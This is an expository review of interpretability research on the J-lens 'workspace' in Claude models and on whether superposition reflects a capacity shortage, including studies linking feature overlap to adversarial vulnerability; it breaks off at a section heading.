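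Averaging reduces effects that depend on a particular context. Suppose a change along one direction raises the score of "Paris" by 5 in one passage out of a hundred and has no effect in the rest. A change of the same size along a perpendicular direction raises the score by 0.5 in every passage. The average effects are 0.05 and 0.5, so the J-lens vector for "Paris" lies close to the second direction. Activity along this vector disposes the model to say "Paris" if the occasion arises, even if it is about to say something else.

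The inner product of an activation vector with each J-lens vector gives a ranked list of tokens. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list at intermediate layers includes "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. An older method, the logit lens, applies the output head directly to inner activations, which is equivalent to replacing J(ℓ) with the identity matrix. It finds many of the same concepts in later layers but often produces noise in earlier ones. On questions that need an unstated intermediate step, removing the J-lens direction for that step changed the output about twice as much as removing the logit lens direction. The J-lens was better than the logit lens even when the researchers averaged over only ten passages.

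### Why the J-space is not a linear subspace

The J-space is the set of all sums of a few J-lens vectors with positive strengths. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues usually allow at most 25 vectors in a sum. To find the J-space component of an activation vector, they use gradient pursuit, a method that adds one J-lens vector at a time and adjusts the strengths to bring the sum closer to the activation. The remainder is the non-J-space component.

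This decomposition is not unique, because there are more tokens than dimensions and the J-lens vectors overlap. For example, when the model computed (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, gradient pursuit chose vectors for the intermediate result 21 that included those for "twent", "26" and "29". An active direction therefore does not always correspond to one concept.

In roughly the first third of the model's layers, the J-lens vectors lie close to a small linear subspace. In later layers they spread out over most of the dimensions of the residual stream, so the J-space's linear dimension indicates almost nothing about how much it holds at one time.

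The spread begins about 38% of the way through the model. From there to about 92%, the top J-lens tokens tend to persist across neighbouring positions and often name abstract concepts. Before this range the readouts are mostly noise, and after it they mostly predict the next token. The researchers call the layers in this range the workspace layers. They acknowledge that earlier layers may hold similar content in a form the lens cannot read, since an average over so many intervening layers could be inaccurate there.

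### Changing what the J-space holds

In one experiment, researchers asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they replaced the item's representation with that of another item from the same category. To get each representation, called a concept vector, they recorded the activations before the model's reply to "Tell me about" the item and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They split each concept vector into a J-space component, made of 16 J-lens vectors, and the remainder.

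The J-space component held a median of only 6–7% of the concept vector's variance. Swapping this component put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in only 5%. When the researchers kept the relevant J-space coordinates at their original values throughout the model, swapping the remainder had no effect, so its earlier effect must have passed through the J-space in later layers.

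They rescaled both swaps to the same size, although the J-space component is normally about a quarter as long as the remainder. The comparison therefore shows that a change of a given size has a much larger effect in the J-space than in the remainder, but not how much each component contributes to an ordinary answer.

The J-lens selects directions by their effect on output tokens, so some influence on what the model reports is also built into the method. Swapping intermediate steps that the model never outputs is a stronger test. When the researchers replaced the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction in the question about legs, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar questions, such swaps produced the expected new answer in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 and in 54% on Haiku 4.5. They took effect in earlier layers than swaps of the answers themselves, which is evidence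 that the "spider" direction does not work simply by containing part of "eight".

The researchers also estimated the intermediate concepts without the J-lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the same concept in different ways. The J-space held about 10–15% of the variance of these estimates. On 90 questions, swapping the J-space component gave the new answer in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for swapping the remainder. The rate for the remainder fell to 6% when the J-space coordinates were held fixed.

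One J-lens vector can also serve several computations. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, language and continent, although each question requires a different fact. Across countries, months, animals and number words, however, only 76 of 192 such swaps put the correct new answer first. Doubling the strength of the swaps raised this to 101. At normal strength, swaps of countries succeeded in 42 of 48 trials and swaps of number words in none. The model may compute with small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them along directions that do not match the J-lens vectors for number words.

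### The same information in different tasks

The J-space would be specialised only if other computations could work without it. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues tested this with information that the model needs for both routine and flexible tasks. Given a Spanish passage, the model could name the language, name an author who wrote in it, continue the passage, or detect a sentence in another language. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space changed the answers to the first two tasks on essentially every trial. The model still continued the passage in Spanish and still detected a French sentence.

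A simpler possible explanation for this difference is that the researchers made the swap only at the positions of the question, so the model might have continued in Spanish by attending directly to the unchanged passage. A second experiment avoided this problem by applying the swap at every position. Its passages had lines of a fixed width, so the model had to keep count of each line's length to break it in the right place. When the model only had to continue the text, the count did not appear in the J-space, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties did not move the line break. When it had to state the length of a line, numbers appeared in the J-space, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. The swap also changed its answer from F to S when it was asked for the first letter of the number.

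Instructions can also change the J-space without changing the rest of the representation. When the model was told to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was written in Python, "python" rose in the J-lens readout. A probe for Python code, with its J-space component removed, barely responded to this instruction but responded strongly to real Python code. With a past-tense sentence, the corresponding probe for tense responded strongly, but "past" stayed far down the J-lens ranking. A property's name can therefore appear in the J-space without the model representing the property elsewhere, and vice versa.

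### Removing the J-space

In a broader test, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position, using light, medium and heavy ablations that covered different ranges of layers. They kept the vectors for tokens the model was already likely to output next, so that the ablation mainly affected internal processing. Heavy ablation reduced accuracy on questions with an unstated intermediate step from nearly perfect to nearly zero. On ordinary text, it changed the most likely next token at far fewer positions than this drop might suggest.

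In tests on fourteen tasks, ablation had almost no effect on multiple-choice exam questions, sentiment classification, judgements of grammar, finding the odd item in a list, or locating an answer in a passage. Performance fell well below that of the unmodified Haiku 4.5 on analogies, translation, summaries, sonnets, simple ciphers and open-ended trivia. Ablation reduced performance on mathematics problems much less when the model wrote out its working than when it had to answer immediately. The researchers suggest that writing down the steps removes the need to keep them in the J-space.

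The tasks the model could still do well mostly involve choosing, classifying or copying, while the tasks it did worse on require it to produce its own answer. Removing directions associated with tokens might therefore impair word retrieval as well as reasoning. The decline on trivia fits this possibility, because many trivia questions require only one fact. The contrast between writing out the work for mathematics problems and answering them immediately is better evidence for the workspace interpretation, since the problems are the same.

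In another experiment, both tasks required the same type of answer, a country. The model read a sentence that implied a country, such as one about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and then had to name either that country or a different one. Removing the implied country's J-lens vector from the first part of the workspace layers hardly affected the model's ability to name that country, but made the model about five times as likely to name it when asked for a different one. An equally large change along another country's vector had a much smaller effect. In this case, the J-space representation was necessary for avoiding the implied country but not for naming it.

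The controls for the broader ablation are less complete. The researchers used random directions as controls for multi-step questions and ordinary text, but the comparison across fourteen tasks used Haiku 4.5 as a reference. In a study of how the model describes its own or another person's experiences, removing the J-space made the descriptions more mechanical, while changes of matched norm along other directions left them close to normal. This is good evidence that the effect on descriptions depends on which directions are changed, and similar controls would make the fourteen-task result more convincing.

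### How much the J-space holds

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues measured the J-space's contents in several ways, and the results differ because each method counts something different:

| Measure | What it counts in the workspace layers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Occupancy | J-lens vectors that improve the reconstruction of an activation more than random directions do | About 25 at a typical position |
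| Share of variance | Variance explained by that many J-lens vectors, beyond what random directions explain | Never more than 10% |
| Unrelated words, all workspace layers | List words already read that rank among the top 25 J-lens tokens in at least one layer | About 6 |
| Unrelated words, one layer | The same count at a single layer | 1 or 2 |
| Related words, all workspace layers | Words from a category of 80 that rank among the top 25 in at least one layer | Nearly all, including words not yet read |

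Occupancy was measured by adding J-lens vectors to the decomposition one at a time until the next vector improved the reconstruction by less than one from an equally large set of random directions. This control is necessary because a large set always contains some directions that match by chance. For example, among 50,000 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the 25 that best match a random vector explain about 8% of its squared length, whereas 25 directions chosen in advance explain 0.6%.

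The control also sets a threshold for occupancy. In this example, the twenty-fifth random direction still adds about 0.26%, so a J-lens vector that adds less would not count, even if the model used it. The count of 25 therefore includes only vectors that stand out from chance matches, and a layer could contain many weaker ones.

Counting vectors may also overstate the number of concepts, since several vectors may represent the same one. The researchers therefore gave the model lists of 80 words and applied the J-lens at each comma. When the words were unrelated, about six of those already read appeared in the readout at any time, and older ones dropped out as the list went on. When the words were related, nearly the whole category appeared within the first few items. After eight animals, for example, the readout contained mostly animal words, whether or not they had been in the list. The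 researchers conclude that the J-space was representing the shared category rather than storing each word separately.

When a list switched from animals to colours, colour words dominated the readout after a single colour. In lists of four 20-word blocks, each category's words persisted throughout their block and disappeared within the first few words of the next. New content, rather than the passage of time, therefore cleared the old words.

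### A limit or light use?

These results are consistent with a store of limited capacity, but part of the apparent competition comes from the measurement. A token can drop out of the top 25 because others became more active, even if its own activation stayed the same. After the model read "shark", the top 25 also contained "whale", "fish", "swimming", "submarine" and "ocean". If each unrelated word brought in five such associates, four words and their associates would fill 24 of the 25 places. The researchers found the same contrast between related and unrelated lists with other cutoffs, but any cutoff based on rank makes tokens compete.

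The model may also not have needed to hold more. It was only reading the lists, and attention lets later positions retrieve information from earlier ones. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues make a similar point when they compare the model with people, whose working memory has no such lossless record of the past. The J-space may therefore have held six words because that many helped with reading at that moment. To find a limit, researchers would have to increase the number of items the model must use at once until its performance fails.

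In one experiment in the paper, the model copied a sentence while concentrating on two things. When both were concepts, such as citrus fruits and farm animals, words for the two appeared at the same positions about as often as expected by chance. When one was a concept and the other was the calculation 3² − 2, the two rarely appeared at the same position. If one was present, the other was present in only 9% of cases, compared with 29% in the control. The result of the calculation still appeared somewhere in 72% of trials, down from 95% when the model had only the calculation to do.

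Two concepts were therefore not enough to reveal a limit, but an active computation did interfere with other content. The interference could mean that the J-space was nearly full, or that the computation and the concept used some of the same mechanisms.

Counting dimensions does not settle the question either. By the formula given earlier for a linear readout with the best cutoff, identifying 25 active features out of 65,536 requires a width of about 880, if their directions are random and nothing else is present. However, the J-space accounts for at most about a tenth of the variance. If the rest of the activation vector were also randomly oriented, its interference would raise the required width to about 8,800. A layer of several thousand dimensions would have plenty of room by the first estimate but not by the second. Which estimate is closer depends on how well training limits the overlap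 between other content and the J-lens vectors.

In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, compare the measurements with human working memory. Anthropic included their response in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They consider 25 active concepts high, since most estimates for people are three or four items, but expect that many of the 25 are redundant or describe different aspects of the same thing. The contents might then be better understood as a single state of mind than as dozens of independent items. The list experiments, which the researchers added after the first draft of this commentary, support that interpretation.

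### What the lens misses

The J-lens has no vector for a concept that takes more than one token. In a question that depended on photosynthesis, it found only the fragment "phot". In the same collection, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, researchers who study consciousness in AI systems, point out that the occupancy measurements could therefore underestimate how much the model holds. The vocabulary can also cause overcounting, because "Dog", "DOG" and the French "chien" may each have a token even if the model represents them as one concept. Nobody knows which of these errors is larger.

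Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues tried two ways to include longer expressions. The first, the template lens, covers about 12,700 common words. For each word, they collected passages that it would naturally complete, averaged the activations just before it, and corrected for directions along which activations generally vary a lot. On questions whose intermediate concept was one to four tokens long, the J-lens became much less reliable as the concept got longer, but the template lens did not. Exchanging "Tchaikovsky" for "Beethoven" with the template lens changed the model's answer about a composer's nationality from Russian to German. Exchanging the J-lens vectors for the first fragments of the names did not. However, the template lens sometimes showed the final answer when it should have shown an intermediate step.

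The second method trains another model to propose phrases whose template vectors add up to the activation. On Haiku 4.5, these phrases explained an average of 31% of the variance. This figure is not directly comparable with the 10% limit for single tokens, because the researchers first rescaled the activations and measured only positions in the model's own replies. The result still suggests that the measured size of the workspace depends heavily on which expressions the lens covers.

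Even a complete vocabulary would not show how concepts relate to each other. A readout that lists "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not specify that the spider has the legs, or that eight is the answer. If the model also stores such relations, counting active concepts misses part of what the workspace contains.

### Do many parts of the model read it?

A global workspace should make its contents available to many processes, so the researchers also looked for evidence of this in the model's weights. They passed single directions through the next MLP layer and divided the size of its output by the typical size for random directions. This ratio, the gain, rose to roughly 10 for J-lens vectors in the workspace layers but stayed near 1 for directions written by individual neurons in the previous layer.

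The method for choosing J-lens vectors probably explains some of this difference. Each vector is a row of W·J(ℓ), and multiplying by J(ℓ) favours directions that later layers, including the next MLP layer, amplify. Butlin and colleagues likewise note that we should expect the lens to find directions with large internal effects, even if those effects have little in common.

A comparison with SAE directions partly answers this objection. The researchers sorted the directions by how strongly their J-lens readouts concentrated on a few tokens. The most concentrated 1% had the highest gain, while the least concentrated half stayed near 1. Concentration does not depend on the size of the readout, so this ordering is better evidence that later layers favour directions linked to particular tokens. Only a minority of SAE directions had concentrated readouts. Excluding those that mainly predicted the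 next token, the share peaked at about 15% of the dictionary. Many of the others seemed to track syntax or details such as the first digit of a page range.

Attention can also carry J-space content between positions. To find the heads responsible, the researchers scored each one by how strongly it transmitted the J-lens vectors and how well it kept them distinct. They then disabled the top 1% of heads in the workspace layers, which they call broadcast heads, and compared the effect with disabling the same number of random heads in the same layers:

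| Measure | Broadcast heads disabled | Random heads disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Top 25 J-lens tokens that stayed in the top 25, at the most affected layers | 67% | 86% |
| Positions where the most likely next token changed | 5% | 2% |

In another test, the researchers added a concept's J-lens vector to the activations while the model read a prompt, then asked whether it detected an unusual thought. Disabling the broadcast heads reduced how often it named the concept from 54% to 9%, while disabling random heads caused no reduction. This result is stronger evidence than the weights alone, because it links particular heads to a behaviour that depends on moving J-space content.

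### One workspace or many accessible representations?

Butlin and colleagues distinguish three claims that the word "workspace" can cover. The first is that a model has a set of representations that it can report and reason with. The second is that these representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters and how it affects later processing. The third is that this stream has the full structure of a global workspace, with specialised modules that compete to enter it and receive its contents. They consider the evidence strong for the first claim and suggestive for the second.

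If separate mechanisms make different concepts accessible, each could have its own limit, and a total of 25 active vectors would not be the capacity of any one mechanism. The broadcast heads are evidence for a shared mechanism, but Butlin and colleagues point out that the heads' scores are averages, so some heads might carry only part of the J-space. The researchers also list as an open question what causes a representation to enter the J-space.

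Dehaene and Naccache asked for evidence of ignition, a sudden switch in the brain that amplifies one interpretation of a stimulus and makes it widely available. The Anthropic researchers responded by replacing a country's name in a sentence with a mixture of two countries' embeddings. In early layers, the activations reflected the proportions of the mixture. From about the start of the workspace layers, they switched sharply to one country or the other, even when the mixture was almost even.

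However, the rest of the activation vector showed a similar switch, although the J-space component changed somewhat more sharply and stabilised in earlier layers. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the model settles on one interpretation around the depth where the workspace begins, but weaker evidence that interpretations compete for limited room in the J-space.

Dehaene and Naccache also suggested testing whether the J-space helps the model connect events across a gap. In preliminary work, the first word of a sequence determined the last, with a varying number of unrelated words between them. Removing the J-space impaired the model's predictions when the gap was long but not when the two words were adjacent. If this result holds up, the J-space may do more to keep information available than the list experiments suggest, because reading a list does not require the model to use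 the earlier words later.

### Replications and explanations

The collection also includes a commentary by Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, which Anthropic describes as including an independent replication of some of the findings on an open-weights model. *J-Space*, a Hugging Face article, works through a small J-lens example on an open model. The original researchers released their code, and the website Neuronpedia hosts J-lens readouts for open models, so others can repeat the measurements. The occupancy and list results described here come from Claude models and may differ for other models.

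Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues found the J-space in a model that had only been pretrained, so learning to predict the next token is enough to produce it. They do not know when it appears during pretraining or how it changes with model size. They explain it mainly by the common format discussed earlier, and suggest two reasons why it might be tied to words. A language model can act only by producing tokens, so later layers have little translating to do if intermediate results are already aligned with the vocabulary. Most of its inputs are also words, which may make tokens the simplest link between input and output.

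Neither reason requires the model to be short of dimensions. The researchers describe the J-space as limited in capacity, partly because it accounts for a small share of the variance. But that share could also be small because the model needs few such representations at a time. Their explanation instead links the workspace to the model's outputs, so a language model that can also generate images might develop a visual part of its workspace.

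## Which observations would show that a capacity limit is the cause?

A model may have a J-space because its residual stream has too few dimensions, because it can keep only a few items active at once, or because many components benefit from a common format. All three would produce a small set of directions with a large effect on the output, so examining one trained model cannot show which is the cause. The same problem arises with overlapping features and specialised modules. Researchers can distinguish the explanations by changing the layer width, the data, the training penalties or the random seed one at a time, because the explanations predict different results.

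### What each explanation predicts

The table lists the likely effects of six changes. Its entries are inferences from mechanisms researchers have described, and only some of these inferences have been tested in experiments. "Overlap" means that feature directions are not perpendicular.

| Explanation | Widen the layer | Make features sparser | Remove the penalty or noise | Decorrelate the data | Change the seed | Rotate the axes |
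|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too little width | Overlap ends near m = d | More features share dimensions | Overlap stays | Overlap stays, arrangement changes | Similar amount, different pairs | Overlap stays |
| Initialisation | Overlap fades slowly, becoming rare near m = d² | Shared neurons survive training longer | Overlap goes if the penalty tied features to neurons | Little change | Different pairs | Overlap stays |
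| Regularisation or energy cost | Structure continues above m = d | Penalty has more influence | Structure disappears | Structure may change | Similar structure | Overlap stays, alignment with neurons goes |
| Correlated data | Structure weakens, unless a penalty preserves it | Correlated features merge less | Structure weakens in wide layers | Structure disappears | Same features group together | Overlap stays |
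| Common format | Subspace stays | Subspace stays | Subspace stays | Subspace stays | New directions, same function | Subspace stays |
| Measurement artefact | Result depends on the tool's settings | SAE merges fewer features | Little change, unless the tool's own penalty changes | SAE merges fewer features | Result varies with the tool's seed | Mixing in neurons may disappear |

Several explanations predict that structure weakens as a layer widens, so that result alone is weak evidence for a shortage of width. The evidence is much stronger if the overlap between features also ends once there is a dimension for every feature, remains when researchers remove penalties and decorrelate the data, and affects different pairs in networks with different seeds. The last result is expected only if the features are interchangeable. If some are rarer than others, a shortage will tend to make the same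 ones overlap every time.

Unlike the other changes, rotation is a way of analysing a trained network and does not change its behaviour. Researchers measure the recorded activations along new axes, and this cannot change the angle between two directions. If some rotation puts every feature on its own axis, the features were already at right angles to each other and were mixed only in the individual neurons, as in the two-neuron example from Shi and colleagues.

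The common-format explanation predicts that none of the six changes will have much effect on the shared subspace, so finding little effect is poor evidence for the explanation. Its distinctive prediction is that the shared subspace should not form if only one later component ever uses a result, because a common format then has no advantage.

### A worked experiment

Suppose researchers train the toy model of Elhage and colleagues on d = 100 independent, equally important features. They use seven widths from 25 to 10,000, four values of p (0.5, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.01), and versions with and without an L1 penalty on the activations. With ten seeds for each combination, they train 7 × 4 × 2 × 10 = 560 small networks.

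The sum of squared cosines over all ordered pairs of features measures their total overlap. If a layer of width m < d stores all d = 100 features with equally long directions, the Welch bound makes this sum at least d(d − m)/m. Once m reaches d, the sum can be zero. Chance collisions at initialisation should leave about d(d − 1)/(4m) opposite pairs, and each pair counts twice, so they contribute about d(d − 1)/(2m). For comparison, random directions have an average squared cosine of 1/m, which gives a sum of d(d − 1)/m.

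| Width m | Smallest possible overlap | Overlap from chance collisions | Overlap of random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 300 | Formula does not apply | 396 |
| 50 | 100 | Formula does not apply | 198 |
| 75 | 33 | Formula does not apply | 132 |
| 100 | 0 | about 50 | 99 |
| 200 | 0 | 25 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

Overlap falls with width in every column, including the one for random directions, which involves no training. Less overlap in a wider layer is therefore compatible with all three accounts, but they differ on the width at which overlap ends. In a layer of 200 neurons, there would be no overlap if a shortage of width were the cause, but about 12 opposite pairs in each network if chance collisions were. Leftover random overlap would give a larger total, made up of thousands of small cosines of around 0.07, with no pairs close to −1.

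The widest layer is the least useful for detecting collisions. At 10,000 neurons, the collision formula predicts only about 2.5 opposite pairs across ten seeds, with roughly an 8% chance of finding none. Finding none would therefore be weak evidence about whether chance causes mixing in narrower networks. At 1,000 neurons, the formula predicts about 25 pairs across the ten seeds, so finding none would be strong evidence against the formula.

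Researchers can run a second check by changing the number of features, d. Doubling d from 100 to 200 moves the end of the shortage from a width of 100 to a width of 200, but it moves the width at which they should expect one collision per network from about 2,500 to about 10,000. Overlap that depends on m/d is therefore evidence of a shortage, whereas collisions would make it depend on m/d².

In narrow layers, overlap also depends on sparsity, because a network may drop features instead of overlapping them if they are active too often. With p = 0.5, a layer of 25 neurons might store only 25 features in perpendicular directions and have no overlap, despite a severe shortage of neurons. Guo and colleagues' formula for the critical width, k̄ ln(d/k̄), gives about 32 for p = 0.2 and 15 for p = 0.05. The formula leaves out a constant factor and applies best to much larger systems, but it suggests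 that a layer of 25 neurons could drop features at p = 0.2 and store them all at p = 0.05. Researchers therefore need to report the number of recoverable features alongside the overlap.

In wide layers, the main complication is unfinished training. For on/off features, the 2p² error of an opposite pair is 400 times smaller at p = 0.01 than at p = 0.2, so separating the pair reduces the error much less. Researchers could train some of the 200-neuron networks ten times longer. If the overlap keeps shrinking, the network was still improving when the original training stopped.

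Removing the L1 penalty then helps to separate the causes. In this model, only the penalty ties features to particular neurons, so overlap caused by a shortage should appear at m = 50 with or without it, while opposite pairs caused by collisions should appear at m = 200 only with it. Comparing networks trained from different seeds also helps. If 12 of the 4,950 possible pairs share a neuron by chance in each network, two networks should have a pair in common only about once in 32 comparisons. If the same pairs appeared in most networks, something in the data or the training setup would have to favour them.

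### Adversarial attacks as a test of overlap

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, ran a version of this experiment and measured a consequence of overlap rather than the overlap alone. Their network receives evidence for each of d classes, compresses it linearly into m dimensions, and has to name the class with the most evidence. An attacker makes a small change to the input, chosen to cause an error. Because the correct answer can be calculated directly from the input, they could recalculate it after each change. They counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer but not the correct one.

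The overlap between class directions determines the best attack. To move an input from class 1 to class 2, the attacker changes each piece of evidence in proportion to the inner product of its direction with w₂ − w₁. Suppose two networks both have w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0, 1), so w₂ − w₁ = (−1, 1). If class 3 has the direction (0.71, 0.71) in the first network, the inner product is 0, and the attack leaves the evidence for class 3 unchanged. If its direction is (0.71, −0.71) in the second, the inner product is −1.41, and the attack reduces that evidence. Both networks have three classes in two dimensions, so the best attack depends on the arrangement of the directions as well as the shortage of dimensions.

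Attacks found by gradient descent closely followed this rule, with average cosine similarities to the predicted direction of 0.92 to 0.97. When m equalled d, the network learned perpendicular directions, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded at any tested size. In that case, an attack could change the answer only by changing which class really had the most evidence.

With fewer dimensions than classes, the network became easier to attack. Accuracy under attack was:

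| Width | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

With one class per dimension, accuracy is below 100% even though no attacks succeeded in the other test, probably because accuracy also reflects errors that the network makes without an attack. Moving right along a row adds classes, which makes the task harder as well as the layer more crowded, so it is fairer to compare cases with similar numbers of classes. Accuracy was 92.0% for five classes in five dimensions, but in two dimensions it was 75.8% for four classes and 31.0% for six.

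Stevinson and colleagues also changed the overlap directly, by forcing one class's direction to stay perpendicular to all the others during training. Attacks between the other classes then did not change the evidence for that class. Together with the result at m = d, this is strong evidence that too little width can create overlap that attackers exploit.

The researchers also varied the data and seeds for the same network. They compared the angles between classes across seeds, using a correlation that is 1 if every pair of classes has the same relationship in both networks. The correlation was about 0.17 with uncorrelated data, between 0.25 and 0.47 when classes occurred in pairs, and between 0.80 and 0.92 when all the classes followed a circular pattern. Classes overlapped even when the data was uncorrelated, but correlations in the data largely determined which classes overlapped. They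 also affected whether an attack on one network worked on another. In networks with seven classes and two dimensions, these attacks succeeded 5% of the time with uncorrelated data and 98% of the time with the circular pattern.

The result at m = d did not carry over to image classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues added a narrow layer before the output of vision transformers that sort images into ten classes, and varied its width from two dimensions to ten:

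| Dimensions | Normal accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy on blurred or noisy images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 11.5% | 50.2% |
| 3 | 78.2% | 12.9% | 66.5% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 13.4% | 74.8% |
| 10 | 89.1% | 13.8% | 77.2% |

The researchers use this comparison to argue that attacks do not work merely because narrow networks are worse in general. If that were the reason, accuracy under attack should have risen with width, as accuracy on blurred and noisy images did. But giving every class its own dimension barely protected the network. The attack overturned about 80% of correct answers with two dimensions and 85% with ten. The form of the attacks did change, with the correlation between their effects on uninvolved classes and the overlap in the output layer falling from 0.89 to 0.16. With ten dimensions, the attacks apparently exploited other weaknesses, perhaps including overlap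 in earlier layers.

Perpendicular directions may also be the wrong standard for a classifier's output layer. The classifier only compares scores, so it can use ten equally spaced directions that add up to zero. Each pair then has a cosine of −1/9, or about −0.11. In the networks with ten dimensions, the average absolute value of the cosines was 0.12. The classification objective could cause some or all of this overlap, and that part would remain in a much wider layer.

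Weight decay could produce the same pattern as a narrow layer. Stevinson and colleagues trained transformers with 384 dimensions and no added bottleneck, and counted the principal components needed to explain 95% of the variance. Stronger weight decay reduced this number from 29 to 6, while the correlation between attacks and overlap rose from 0.14 to 0.79. The attacks alone therefore can't distinguish a layer with too few dimensions from one that leaves most of its dimensions unused.

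### Is superposition the main cause of attacks?

Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples and may be the main one. An attacker could make small changes to many features that interfere with a target feature, so that their effects on it add up, and repeat this at every layer.

In one study, researchers trained 30 versions of a toy model with 100 features and 20 dimensions, varying the share of active features from all of them to a tenth. When fewer features were active, the networks stored more features per dimension and became easier to attack. For attacks built directly from the weights, the correlation between features per dimension and vulnerability was about 0.99. Training networks on attacked inputs reduced both their vulnerability and the number of features they stored.

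The first experiment changed sparsity at a fixed width, so the data changed along with the superposition. Gorton and Lewis expect this to make them underestimate the effect, because sparse inputs should leave fewer routes for an attack. Training on attacked inputs is a useful check because it changes superposition without changing the original data. But the amount of superposition was not the only thing that mattered, since vulnerability dipped when features formed opposite pairs, and the adversarially trained networks were often more robust than expected from their number of features per dimension.

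They could not change superposition directly in the image classifier ResNet-18, so they relied on the lower SAE error in robust networks described earlier. They could not think of anything other than reduced superposition that would lower this error. But robust training might also make activations vary along fewer directions, which would make them easier to reconstruct with an SAE limited to 8 or 16 active directions, whether or not features overlapped. A strong attack also increased the average number of active SAE directions in the last stage from 126 to 351. This is consistent with the attack spreading through interference, but unusual inputs might activate more SAE directions for other reasons.

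Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training sometimes increased the number of effective features, which is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the claim that superposition causes adversarial vulnerability. The ten-dimensional image classifiers do not refute that claim, because their earlier layers may still contain superposition. To test it properly, researchers would have to relieve the capacity shortage throughout a network. For now, the evidence supports the view that superposition is sufficient to cause vulnerability in small networks, which is also how Stevinson and colleagues describe their result.

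### Splitting neurons without adding weights

Widening a layer normally adds weights as well as neurons. In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) added neurons while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed. They split each hidden neuron in a partly trained network into two or four, each with a different share of the original neuron's input weights. Each new neuron also received a copy of the original's output weights, so they removed the smallest weights to offset the increase. In most experiments, they then trained the split and original networks for the same additional time.

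In one test, the network read 32 on/off inputs in eight groups of four and had to detect whether any group had all four inputs on. The original network, with eight neurons, was 78.7% accurate. Splitting each neuron in two raised accuracy to 99.4% when every group's inputs stayed together, and to 88.7% when the inputs were divided at random.

Random splitting helps because two groups of inputs can interfere in a neuron only if it receives both. Kong and colleagues calculate that splitting each neuron in two cuts the expected number of these overlaps by a factor of about 2⁷, or 128. But random splitting also breaks up useful groups. A random even split of 32 inputs keeps a particular group of four together only about 10% of the time. With eight neurons, there is roughly a 40% chance that none of the smaller neurons receives the whole group, which may explain why random splitting worked less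 well.

The researchers also reported that feature capacity rose and that the neurons' weights became less similar. Part of this follows from splitting the neurons. Two halves of the same neuron have no inputs in common, so their cosine is 0. Random halves of two different neurons share about a quarter of the inputs, and each half has about half the original squared length, so on average their cosine is half what it was before the split. The higher accuracy is better evidence that the original neurons were harmfully crowded.

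Networks with the same number of neurons and nonzero weights as the split networks, but without separate inputs for the smaller neurons, generally did worse. The benefit therefore came from using the extra neurons to keep inputs apart, not from their number alone. This strengthens the case that collisions in neurons limited performance.

The gains shrank in networks that already had many neurons, which is again what a shortage of neurons would produce. But when Kong and colleagues increased the number of image classes along with the number of neurons, the gains shrank much less. The wider networks had more to represent, so they were still short of neurons. All of these networks were small, and none was a transformer language model, but the experiment shows how researchers can vary the number of neurons while keeping the number of weights fixed.

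### A negative result in time-series forecasting

A task may also be too simple to exceed a network's capacity. *Superposition Is Not Necessary* (Yıldırım, 2026) studied transformers that forecast quantities such as electricity use, traffic and exchange rates. A model with one layer and as few as 16 residual dimensions performed about as well as a published three-layer version on several datasets, though worse on some others. Simple linear models are also competitive on these tasks, so the transformers plausibly need few features.

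To look for superposition, Yıldırım trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the MLP activations. The smallest SAE had half as many directions as the layer had neurons, and the largest had four times as many. When the SAEs' reconstructions replaced the original activations, the effect on forecasting error differed by only 0.214% on average between the smallest and largest SAEs. Multiplying the ten most active SAE directions by five changed the forecasts by an average of 0.031 in standardised units. Yıldırım concluded that the models could forecast well without strong superposition.

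These results are consistent with an undemanding task, but an insensitive test could also produce them. The average difference between dictionaries hides some variation. On one traffic forecast, the reconstruction increased the error by 2.99% with the smallest dictionary and 1.23% with the largest. About two-thirds of the largest dictionary's directions were never active there, so counting inactive directions would not have revealed its advantage. On the other seven datasets, at most 7% were inactive, so the largest dictionaries used many more directions than the layer had neurons. As with other SAEs, this does not establish superposition, but it suggests that the dictionaries are less redundant than they appear from the forecasting scores.

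The size of the interventions' effect is also difficult to judge without knowing how much equally large changes in random directions would have done. On the shortest weather forecasts, the average change was 0.029, while the model's average error was 0.199. An ablation confirmed that the MLP layer was active, but the rest of the model may still have supplied most of the information used in the forecasts.

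A positive control would show how sensitive the SAE test is. Researchers could train the same transformer on artificial series with 100 known, sparse patterns and give it a layer of only 20 neurons. If the test detected superposition there, its failure to detect any on the real datasets would be much stronger evidence that superposition was absent. Researchers could also narrow the layer on the real tasks until forecasts became worse. If superposition appeared only near that point, this would suggest that the original models had more capacity than they needed.

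### When a wider model learns more features

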